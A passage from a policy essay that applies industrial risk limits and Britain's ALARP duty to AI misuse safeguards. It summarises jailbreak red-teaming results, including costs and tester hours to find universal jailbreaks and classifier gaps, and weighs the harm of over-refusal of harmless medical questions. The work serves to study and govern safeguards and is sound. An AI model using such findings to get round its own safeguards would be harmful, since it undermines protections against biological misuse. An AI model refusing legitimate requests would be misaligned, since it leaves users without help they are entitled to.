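| Separate checks of question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| Question and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

Testers in the reward programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but expert testers outside the programme did, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

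One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts looks better than the one in 58,000 that the British line for dangerous goods would allow. But the target concerns risk, and an attempt is only one message to the model. The testers averaged 114 attempts an hour, so the whole exercise took 1,736 hours, about a year's work for one person. If every hour was equally likely to reveal a vulnerability, someone who spent 1,000 hours would find one with a probability of

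1 − e^(−1,000/1,736) ≈ 44%.

This probably overstates the danger from a typical novice, who has less skill than the testers and may lose account access, but it could understate the danger from an expert team.

The improvement over the oldest system is also uncertain. At that system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time.

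Getting past the safeguards can make a model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult four-option science questions. It scored 74% normally, 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive much worse help than an unprotected model would give, but how much worse depends on the attack.

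Government testers have had more success at defeating safeguards than the participants in Anthropic's programme. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). An expert needed ten minutes to defeat one leading model's biological safeguards with a publicly known method, but more than seven hours to develop a new attack on a leading model released six months later. In another model, biological safeguards took five hours to defeat, while safeguards against a different kind of misuse took ten minutes.

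The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to find a jailbreak. But in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the time an expert needs may become a poor measure of safety.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures the cost of an attack in dollars. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models. It found universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58 and in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found none in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI held back some attacks, and experts who adapted its attacks found about ten times as many jailbreaks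 for some models. The lowest of these costs matters most if an attacker can choose any of the four models.

GPT-6 Astra resists known attacks much better than its predecessor. The table shows how often each OpenAI model refused adversarial prompts when tested without the classifiers that protect it in normal use, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
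|---|---|---|
| Biological, high risk | 5.8% (3.6 to 8.1) | 97.3% (95.6 to 98.7) |
| Biological, severe | 10.3% (7.4 to 13.5) | 98.2% (96.8 to 99.5) |
| Cyber | 59.0% (53.9 to 64.1) | 91.5% (88.4 to 94.4) |

OpenAI wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores do not measure how it performs in ordinary use. Half the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes Astra's scores more convincing.

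In SecureBio's test with safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused more harmless ones. On OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety, even without the extra safeguards. The apparent failure rate ranges from 0.2% to 17%, depending on who chose the requests and what counted as a failure. SecureBio has noted that answers a model should have refused to give can vary widely in risk.

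Four private organizations also looked for serious jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated search found some jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks, and the company then addressed them. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

### From testers' hours to yearly risk

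None of these tests measures a leak rate. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose using the time testers need to defeat the safeguards to estimate yearly risk. They describe a hypothetical company that runs its model on its own servers and must argue that the risk is below a threshold, much as a British nuclear operator must.

The company starts with a time-cost curve, which gives the chance that an attack succeeds if the attacker spends a certain amount of time on it. Experts draw one curve for a world without the model and another for the unprotected model. They also estimate attackers' "willingness to pay", meaning how long they would persist before giving up. If p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how attackers are distributed by the time they would spend, then

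yearly risk = attempts a year × damage per success × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers.

Testers then try to get answers to a set of harmful requests and record how long they spend evading the safeguards. The company adds this time to the curve for the unprotected model. If a task would take three months with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards takes another three, an attacker needs six months. The company does not ban testers' accounts during the main test, but it adds the delay a ban would have caused. A different team measures that delay by trying to get new accounts.

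As an invented example of how this produces a leak rate, suppose there are ten attempts a year and evading the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work. An attacker willing to spend six months would then get only as far as he would have in three months with an unprotected model.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without the model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with safeguards |
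|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 6 months | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 years | 10% | 5% | 20% | 12% |
| Successful attacks a year | | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The leak rate is (0.18 − 0.08)/(0.41 − 0.08), or about 30%. Safeguards that double the time an attack takes would therefore barely meet the individual limit in this example and miss HSE's point by a factor of nearly 14.

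Seven hours of expert effort is less than 1% of six months' full-time work. If a novice could copy the expert's jailbreak and use it for the rest of the project, the safeguards would hardly reduce his chance of success. They would reduce it much more if the company fixed each weakness quickly, because he would have to keep finding new ones. Clymer and colleagues assume that the company updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours using any jailbreaks it has found.

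The company keeps testing after release, since many more people will then be looking for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the threshold, the company has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is fast enough, the safety case simulates a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In the published simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers need time to use the help they get. A month would be too long for an attack that takes only days.

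This method estimates expected harm, so it suits a limit like Reclamation's 0.001 expected deaths a year. To compare the result with a criterion line, the company would have to repeat the calculation for each size of attack.

### The assumptions that matter most

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a company can choose cautious values to allow for this. Several could change the result a great deal:

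- **The attackers are novices.** The safety case covers individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. In Righetti's estimate, trained biologists carry out about 13% of the attacks that AI adds, so safeguards that stopped every novice but no biologist would have a leak rate of about one in eight. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who are also outside the safety case.
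- **The number of attempts is fixed.** Nearly half of the added risk in Righetti's estimate comes from extra attempts.
- **The testers are at least as capable as the attackers.** They also need similar resources. FAR.AI's $14,000 is less than half of what a novice in the safety case might have.
- **The test requests resemble real ones.** An attacker may ask ordinary biology questions that a tester would not think to include.
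- **The safeguards in the test are the ones in use.** Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had not covered contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The last of these is easy to overlook, because testing a classifier cannot show where the company has failed to switch it on. If one attacker in 100 has access to an unprotected version, the leak rate is about 1% even if the classifiers are perfect everywhere else. That would use up nearly half of the 2.2% allowed under HSE's point.

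Cautious values can also overstate the risk. If a company doubles each of six inputs it multiplies together, its estimate becomes 64 times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model.

Companies have not published estimates in this form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the risk that its models help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Its evidence includes classifiers, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and searches for jailbreaks already in circulation. A regulator cannot tell from the report's phrase whether the leak rate is below one in 45.

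### How much can testing prove?

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible after n trials without a failure, which is about 3/n when p is small. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

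Each trial used to estimate a leak rate should represent a whole attack rather than a single prompt. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that a trial takes one person six months and that the rate per attacker equals the leak rate.

| Target, applied to epidemics | Trials needed, with no failures | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit, 1 in 3 | 8 | 4 |
| HSE's point alone, 1 in 45 | 135 | 68 |
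| Flat limit, 1 in 900 | 2,700 | 1,350 |
| US large-release figure, 1 in 9,000 | 27,000 | 13,500 |
| HSE's point extended at slope -1, 1 in 580,000 | 1.7 million | 870,000 |

The 1,736 hours of testing on Anthropic's final system amount to fewer than two of these trials. At $100 an hour, the 135 trials needed for HSE's point would cost about $14 million, which a large company could afford. Testing against the flat limit would cost about $270 million, and the developer might replace the model before the testing was finished.

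One failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half, because the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 4.7/n. If the company repairs the weakness, the earlier trials no longer count in full, because they tested a different system. The repair may have made the system safer or introduced another weakness.

Short tests with prompts are cheaper but prove much less. The confidence intervals in OpenAI's jailbreak tests suggest that each category had roughly 400 prompts. Even a perfect score on 400 independent prompts would show only that the failure rate for prompts of that kind is below about 0.75%.

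Software engineers faced the same problem with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, or 114,000 years of flying. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) both concluded that testing could not establish such low failure rates. Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several versions of a program as a way to prove reliability, because the calculation would assume that the versions fail independently, and nobody could test that assumption well enough either.

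Littlewood and Strigini showed that a failure-free record is, by itself, weak evidence of future reliability. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at first, a system that has run for time t without failure has a t/(t + s) chance of running for a further time s without failure. So after a year without failures, the chance of another year without one is only 50%.

By this result, a company has better odds if it has to vouch for only one month at a time. After 12 months without a failure, the chance of getting through the next month is 12/13, or 92%. The remaining risk of about 8% a month means that even a company with a good record would need to be able to respond quickly. The calculation also assumes that the company notices every failure and that attackers do not improve.

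*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict failures among millions of queries by testing far fewer. Each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, and most of these probabilities are tiny. The method uses the ten test queries with the highest probabilities to estimate how quickly the highest probability rises with the number of queries, and assumes that this pattern continues.

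Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-100-million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 has a chance of about one in 32,000, and the worst of a million about one in 340. Developers could use this forecast to spot the rising risk even though a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have recorded no harmful answers.

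The forecast depends on future queries coming from the same population as the test queries. This assumption is more reasonable for ordinary users than for attackers, who search for queries unlike any in the test. A new jailbreak could suddenly make the pattern in the test results irrelevant.

Records of real misuse avoid the problem of choosing realistic tests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at biological misuse. These cases show that some people try, but calculating a leak rate also requires the number of attackers the company missed. Disguised testers could help estimate that number. If the company detects 80% of testers, four detected attackers would suggest that it missed about one more. This estimate would be valid only if real attackers were as easy to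 detect as testers.

### Models that anyone can download

The safety case depends on the developer's control of the servers. A developer that releases a model's weights can't monitor users or ban their accounts. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques remove refusal training using few resources, and that users can disable any separate classifiers. Its testers needed about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

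The developer also cannot recall or repair the copies, so a correction within a month is impossible. It would have to show before release that the risk will stay below the limit for as long as people keep the weights, even if others build better tools around the model or publish ways to retrain it. If attackers can easily remove every safeguard, the leak rate will be close to one. An open-weight model could then meet a limit only if it added little risk without safeguards, or if downstream controls were strong enough.

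Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This safeguard is more durable than refusals, which an attacker can switch off. The UK AI Security Institute cites *Deep Ignorance* (2025) as early evidence that filtering can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but adds that nobody yet knows how precise or effective filtering can be in practice.

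An attacker might restore some of the missing knowledge by giving the model scientific papers or training it further. Help with laboratory work is also hard to filter out, because much of it uses the same knowledge as ordinary biology. A fair test would therefore give testers the weights, a computing budget and access to published research, then measure how much of the unfiltered model's help they could recover. If they recovered enough to restore a fifth of the AI-attributable risk, the leak rate would be 20%, nine times the rate that would meet HSE's point.

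Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. Suppose closed models with perfect safeguards gain a dangerous ability, and an equally capable open model without effective safeguards appears eight months later. Attackers could then use the open model for 28 of the first 36 months. If they switched to it as soon as it appeared, the industry-wide leak rate over those three years would be about 78%, or 89% with a four-month gap.

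Good safeguards on closed models would still prevent attacks during those months. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and companies can prepare for the ability to become widely available. The value of the delay depends on whether they use it to improve controls such as DNA screening and outbreak response.

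## How much safeguarding would ALARP require?

Suppose AI developers had the British duty to keep risks ALARP, which means reducing them until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They would then have to adopt a barrier that cost $50 million a year and removed all the remaining AI-attributable risk, unless the leak rate was already about one in 20,000 or lower. This threshold is much stricter than HSE's point for industrial sites, which allows one in 45, but looser than any of the sloping criterion lines when they are extended from accidents with up to about a thousand deaths to epidemics that could kill millions.

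### The test from Edwards v National Coal Board

The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed by a fall in an underground roadway. According to the judgment, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may omit a precaution only if they can show "a gross disproportion between them". The owner therefore bears the burden of proof and must take a precaution even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit. The court added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should receive.

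The courts have never said how much disproportion is gross, and HSE has no formula for it. Inspectors use rules of thumb that HSE gave to the Sizewell B inquiry. For risks to workers, a company might have to spend up to three times what a precaution is worth, which is a disproportion factor of three. For risks to the public, the factor is about two when the risk is low and about ten when it is high. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes a factor above ten as unlikely.

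These calculations only support a decision. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, guidance for inspectors issued in October 2025, describes the test as mainly qualitative. An operator must say what more it could do to reduce the risk, then justify not doing it. If similar sites already use a precaution successfully, inspectors treat it as "relevant good practice" and normally expect the operator to adopt it without any calculation.

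### The value of preventing a death

To compare a precaution's cost with its benefit, an analyst needs a monetary value for each death it prevents. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts this at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers costs such as lost output.

HSE's checklist applies an older value, £1,336,800, to a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Preventing the deaths is worth

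20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684.

Including the value of preventing injuries brings the total to £9,283, so with a disproportion factor of ten the company might have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. The sum is small because the plant causes only 0.0002 expected deaths a year. Righetti estimates that a future AI system would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, 60 million times as many.

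At Righetti's value of $8.75 million a life, the AI-attributable risk amounts to about $100 billion a year. HSE's value, about $3 million at $1.33 to the pound, would reduce the total to about $36 billion. But ONR thinks it is usually right to include clean-up and wider economic damage when an accident affects people outside the site. The $100 billion covers only deaths, and an epidemic would also cause a great deal of economic damage.

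### Where the duty stops

If the leak rate is s, the harm that remains is worth s × $100 billion a year. A barrier that would remove all of it is compulsory as long as

yearly cost ≤ disproportion factor × s × $100 billion.

With a cost of $50 million and a factor of ten, s is 0.00005, or one in 20,000. For other costs and factors, the table shows the leak rate at which a developer could stop. A factor of one is an ordinary cost-benefit comparison.

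| Yearly cost of the barrier | Factor of 1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| $50 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| $500 million | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 2,000 |
| $5 billion | 1 in 20 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 200 |

A real barrier would remove only part of the remaining risk. Suppose a developer has four invented barriers available and considers the best value first:

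| Barrier | Yearly cost | Share of remaining risk removed | Yearly benefit | Cost divided by benefit | Leak rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 95% | $95 billion | 0.001 | 1 in 20 |
| B | $200 million | 90% | $4.5 billion | 0.04 | 1 in 200 |
| C | $500 million | 80% | $400 million | 1.25 | 1 in 1,000 |
| D | $1 billion | 50% | $50 million | 20 | 1 in 2,000 |

The developer must install A, B and C but not D, so it may stop at one in 1,000. If D's cost fell to $400 million, its ratio would fall to eight, and a regulator using a factor of ten would require D. The duty therefore becomes stricter as safeguards become cheaper, unlike a fixed limit.

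Under HSE's checklist, the operator bears most of the burden of an uncertain estimate. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost above the gross disproportion threshold but less than three times it is not a convincing reason to refuse a precaution, unless the operator has already used the extreme value. At the top of Righetti's range for the added risk, the harm is valued at about $1.1 trillion a year, and the $50 million barrier would be compulsory even if it reduced that harm by only one part in 220,000.

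The requirement also depends on whose deaths the regulator counts. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so if deaths were spread evenly worldwide and a British regulator counted only those in Britain, the same barrier would be compulsory only down to about one in 170.

### Why the strictest lines go further

The table below shows the monetary value of the harm that would remain at the leak rate each limit would allow. The last column shows the most that ALARP would require a developer to spend each year to eliminate that harm, using a disproportion factor of ten. Most of these limits come from accidents far smaller than the epidemics they are applied to here.

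| Limit, applied to epidemics | Allowed leak rate | Remaining harm a year | Most the developer must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk of 1 in a million | 1 in 3 | $33 billion | $330 billion |
| HSE's point alone | 1 in 45 | $2.2 billion | $22 billion |
| Flat limit of 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 900 | $110 million | $1.1 billion |
| US large-release figure | 1 in 9,000 | $11 million | $110 million |
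| HSE's point extended at slope -1 | 1 in 580,000 | $170,000 | $1.7 million |
| Reclamation's 0.001 expected deaths | 1 in 24 million | $4,200 | $42,000 |
| Dutch line, 0.001/N² | 1 in 60 trillion | Less than a cent | 2 cents |

A criterion line caps frequency regardless of cost. To meet HSE's point extended at a slope of -1, a developer might have to keep paying for $50 million barriers when the remaining risk was 0.02 expected deaths a year, or about $2.4 billion per death prevented. Justifying that under ALARP would take a disproportion factor of about 290, and justifying the Dutch line the same way would take a factor of 30 billion. HSE allows a higher factor when an accident could kill many people, but large-event aversion can raise it only to about ten.

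The reverse is true for the lenient limits. A developer that only just met HSE's point would still have to spend up to $22 billion a year to remove the remaining risk, if a barrier that could do so were available.

Under ONR's guidance, however, a risk can be ALARP and still be unacceptable. If a regulator adopted the extended HSE line, a developer could not justify exceeding it by showing that the next barrier was too expensive.

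### What safeguards cost

Anthropic publishes the extra computing its classifiers use as a percentage, so a dollar figure requires an assumption about the developer's size. The table assumes a company that spends $10 billion a year on running its models, has 100 million users, and expects a new model to earn $5 billion in profit over a one-year life. The 23% is the overhead Anthropic reported for its 2025 classifiers, and the 1% is an assumed figure for a more efficient design such as its 2026 version. The $2 price of an identity check is also assumed.

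| Safeguard | Cost | Compulsory down to a leak rate of |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that add 23% to computing | $2.3 billion | 1 in 430 |
| Classifiers that add 1% | $100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Identity checks for every user | $200 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Identity checks for one million users of advanced biology | $2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| One month's delay, with sales postponed | $15 million | 1 in 67,000 |
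| One month's delay, with sales lost | $420 million | 1 in 2,400 |

The last column again uses a factor of ten and generously assumes that the safeguard removes all the remaining risk. If it removed only half, it would be required only at leak rates above twice the one shown.

The two rows on delay differ because of a rule in HSE's checklist. If a plant shuts down to install a safety measure and makes up the production later, the operator may count only the interest on the delayed income (3.5% a year in the table) and any extra running costs. Similarly, an AI developer loses little if its customers wait a month, but it loses the month's profit if they sign up with a rival or if the model becomes obsolete on the same date despite the delay.

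HSE's approach is stranger for wrongly refused questions, because it counts only costs that fall on the company. Those would include lost subscriptions but not the time a biologist wastes rewording a harmless question. If people send the company 100 million ordinary requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.38%, as in Anthropic's 2025 system, produces 139 million wrong refusals a year. The 2026 version's rate of 0.05% produces 18 million. If each one wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the improvement saves users about $120 million a year, none of which would count in the company's ALARP calculation.

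ONR expects operators to consider whether a safety measure creates new risks, so a regulator could count deaths that follow when a model refuses a medical question or slows vaccine research. Using Righetti's figure of 12,000 expected deaths a year, reducing the leak rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would prevent about 11 of them. If the extra refusals caused more than 11 deaths a year worldwide, the change would do more harm than good, even if it cost the developer nothing. Nobody has measured how many deaths refusals cause, but 11 is a small number for a product that many people ask about their health. At leak rates this low, wrongly refused medical questions are a better reason to stop adding safeguards than the cost of computing.

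### Objections to the test

A developer cannot know in advance what an inspector will consider grossly disproportionate, and this problem would be worse for AI than for chemical plants. ONR says that relevant good practice is less helpful in novel situations, where an operator has to argue more of the case from first principles. Still, raising the disproportion factor from one to ten moves the stopping point only tenfold, whereas the choice between criterion lines moves it by factors of thousands or more. A regulator could also publish the disproportion factor and the value of a life it intends to use.

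The test may also encourage too much caution. The economist John Fingleton led a taskforce on British nuclear regulation that reported in November 2025. The UK government's reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), agreed that nuclear practice had drifted towards excessive caution "without meaningful safety improvements". It cited ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site, which is less than 1% of the 2.6 millisieverts that an average person in Britain receives each year from all sources.

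The taskforce wanted to replace gross disproportion with a broader test of what is proportionate. Lloyd Nail, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, points out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025) that in 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called the existing test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. His firm had proposed a nearly identical replacement to the taskforce, so he is not neutral. The government has promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation but says it will maintain the present level of protection. If the new definition amounted to a factor of one, the $50 million barrier would be compulsory only down to one in 2,000. In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that promised clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

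According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), the proposed test would consider whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity. An AI regulator using this test could weigh lost research as well as the company's costs. This would correct the odd treatment of refused questions, but it would also give developers an argument that is hard to check, because they could say that almost any delay postpones a cure. The regulator could reasonably ask for evidence about the particular work a barrier obstructs, such as how many virologists it turned away and what they did instead.

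The same arithmetic could also justify removing safeguards. Suppose better DNA screening cut the AI-attributable risk to $10 billion a year. A developer with a leak rate of one in 20,000 might then argue that its last $50 million barrier had become grossly disproportionate. HSE and ONR anticipate this argument and do not let operators use a cost-benefit analysis to reject relevant good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. Under this rule, a developer could replace an expensive classifier with a cheaper one that works as well, but could not switch it off to save money. The rule may also make a company hesitate to try an extra safeguard, which would be hard to drop if the industry adopted it as good practice. ONR limits this problem by distinguishing good practice from best practice, which it does not normally demand.

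Competition weakens the test more seriously. ONR ignores whether an operator can afford a precaution, so a small developer could not refuse one for lack of money. But lost profits count as a cost, and a company that adds a barrier will lose more customers if its rivals have none. The benefit also shrinks, because attackers can switch to a rival's model. If 90% of those the barrier blocks succeed that way, it prevents a tenth as many deaths, and the company must pay $50 million for it only if the risk is at least one in 2,000.

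As with a risk limit, a regulator can avoid this by treating the industry as a whole. If ten developers each had to spend $50 million, the total cost would be $500 million against a risk of $100 billion, and the barrier would again be compulsory down to one in 2,000. This is looser than the single-developer figure of one in 20,000, which treated one company as responsible for all the risk, but the threshold would no longer depend on what the least careful company did.

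### The American retreat from ALARA

American radiation safety has a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. For about 50 years the NRC has required nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material to keep doses as far below the legal limits as practical. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model behind it, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe.

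In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and rely on the dose limits instead, with stricter precautions for workers as their expected doses approach those limits. The main limits, 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public, would not change, although Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) notes that the limits for radioactive effluent would rise. Existing licensees could keep their current programmes. The NRC had apparently not issued a final rule by late November. According to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026), the Department of Energy has already stopped using ALARA.

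The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers to obey a 55 mph speed limit and also to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes experts on both sides. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, thought ALARA was a fair idea, but that disagreement about what is reasonable had forced companies into ever stricter measures. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, warned that without it companies would lose an incentive to keep up practices that protect workers and the public.

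Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the NRC considered adopting a threshold below which radiation would count as safe, but rejected the idea because the science did not support one. The NRC argues that ALARA produced uncertainty, subjective enforcement and spending with little benefit, not that doses below the limits are harmless. These complaints concern how inspectors and companies applied the principle, and Britain has responded to similar ones by trying to redefine its test while keeping the duty. Anyone who proposes ALARP for AI should still expect the same complaints, and can no longer present the principle as settled practice in nuclear safety.

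Relying on limits alone is also harder to justify for AI. The NRC says its dose limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, so a plant that just meets them should do little harm. A developer that only met HSE's point, applied to epidemics, would still leave about 270 expected deaths a year. Without a duty like ALARP, it would not have to spend $50 million to prevent them.

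## Who sets risk limits for AI now, and should they be numerical?

AI companies set most of their own limits, and those limits describe what a model may be able to do, not how often it may contribute to a catastrophe. California requires large developers to publish their safety policies, and a European Union code of practice requires the companies that sign it to send theirs to regulators, but both let the companies decide how much risk is tolerable. A numerical limit would be better, even with today's poor risk estimates, as long as doubtful cases get a closer look instead of being decided by the number alone.

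### What the laws require

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 50 deaths or $1 billion. Neither law sets a tolerable frequency. HSE's criterion for industrial sites uses almost the same severity but also includes a frequency, and a legislature could add one to its own definition.

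SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The law may therefore discourage precise promises, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep successful jailbreaks below 1% than a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards.

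The European Union's AI Act goes a little further by requiring companies to consider the severity and probability of the risks from their most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice and sending its framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code asks each company to set its own criteria for accepting a risk, so two companies could accept very different probabilities of the same disaster and both comply.

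### What the companies have promised

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. They could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or by other factors. Most of the frameworks that followed rely on capabilities. The table compares three of these frameworks, in the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025.

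| Company | Capability thresholds | Standard for misuse safeguards | Tolerable probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two levels, High and Critical | Resist jailbreaks, detect misuse and restrict access to trusted users | None stated |
| Anthropic | A series of safety levels | Realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | Mostly one critical level for each danger | No measurable target | None stated |

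Anthropic's phrase "highly unlikely" could mean that 5% of attackers get through, or 1%. If the leak rate is the same and a regulator applies HSE's industrial limit to epidemics, the model fails to meet the limit at 5% but meets it at 1%.

Companies also disagree about how much harm counts as catastrophic. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from attacks with weapons of mass destruction or on critical infrastructure. A biological attack that killed 200 people and injured few others would count for xAI but not for OpenAI.

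Some frameworks contain numbers. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. NVIDIA scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but does not seem to connect the scores to specific ways harm could happen. Numbers like these can make a policy easier to check without limiting the number of deaths it might allow.

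Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better without devising new commitments.

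The scores are based on companies' documents, so a company with strong but unpublished practices would score badly, and one that broke its promises could score well. The criteria come from a risk management framework that several of the same researchers had helped to write, and SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, to write its policy. Other assessments rank some companies in a different order. These limitations don't affect the most important finding here, that no company stated its tolerable risk as a severity combined with a probability or documented how it had chosen its tolerance.

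Limits that companies set for themselves are also easy to loosen. The Anthropic policy in the study allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

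### The case for a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues favour stating a tolerable risk mainly because a limit is supposed to control harm to society. A capability threshold can restrict a model that would do little damage, or fail to limit a danger that depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. In 2024 they found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause a disaster and gave much less attention to how likely that was.

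A common unit also helps a company divide its safety budget. Suppose its capability thresholds leave 100 expected deaths a year from cyberattacks on hospitals and 10,000 from epidemics, and that $10 million would halve either risk. Spending the money on preventing cyberattacks would save 50 lives a year, compared with 5,000 for epidemics. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could learn this from risk estimates alone. A risk threshold would also oblige the company to act on those estimates.

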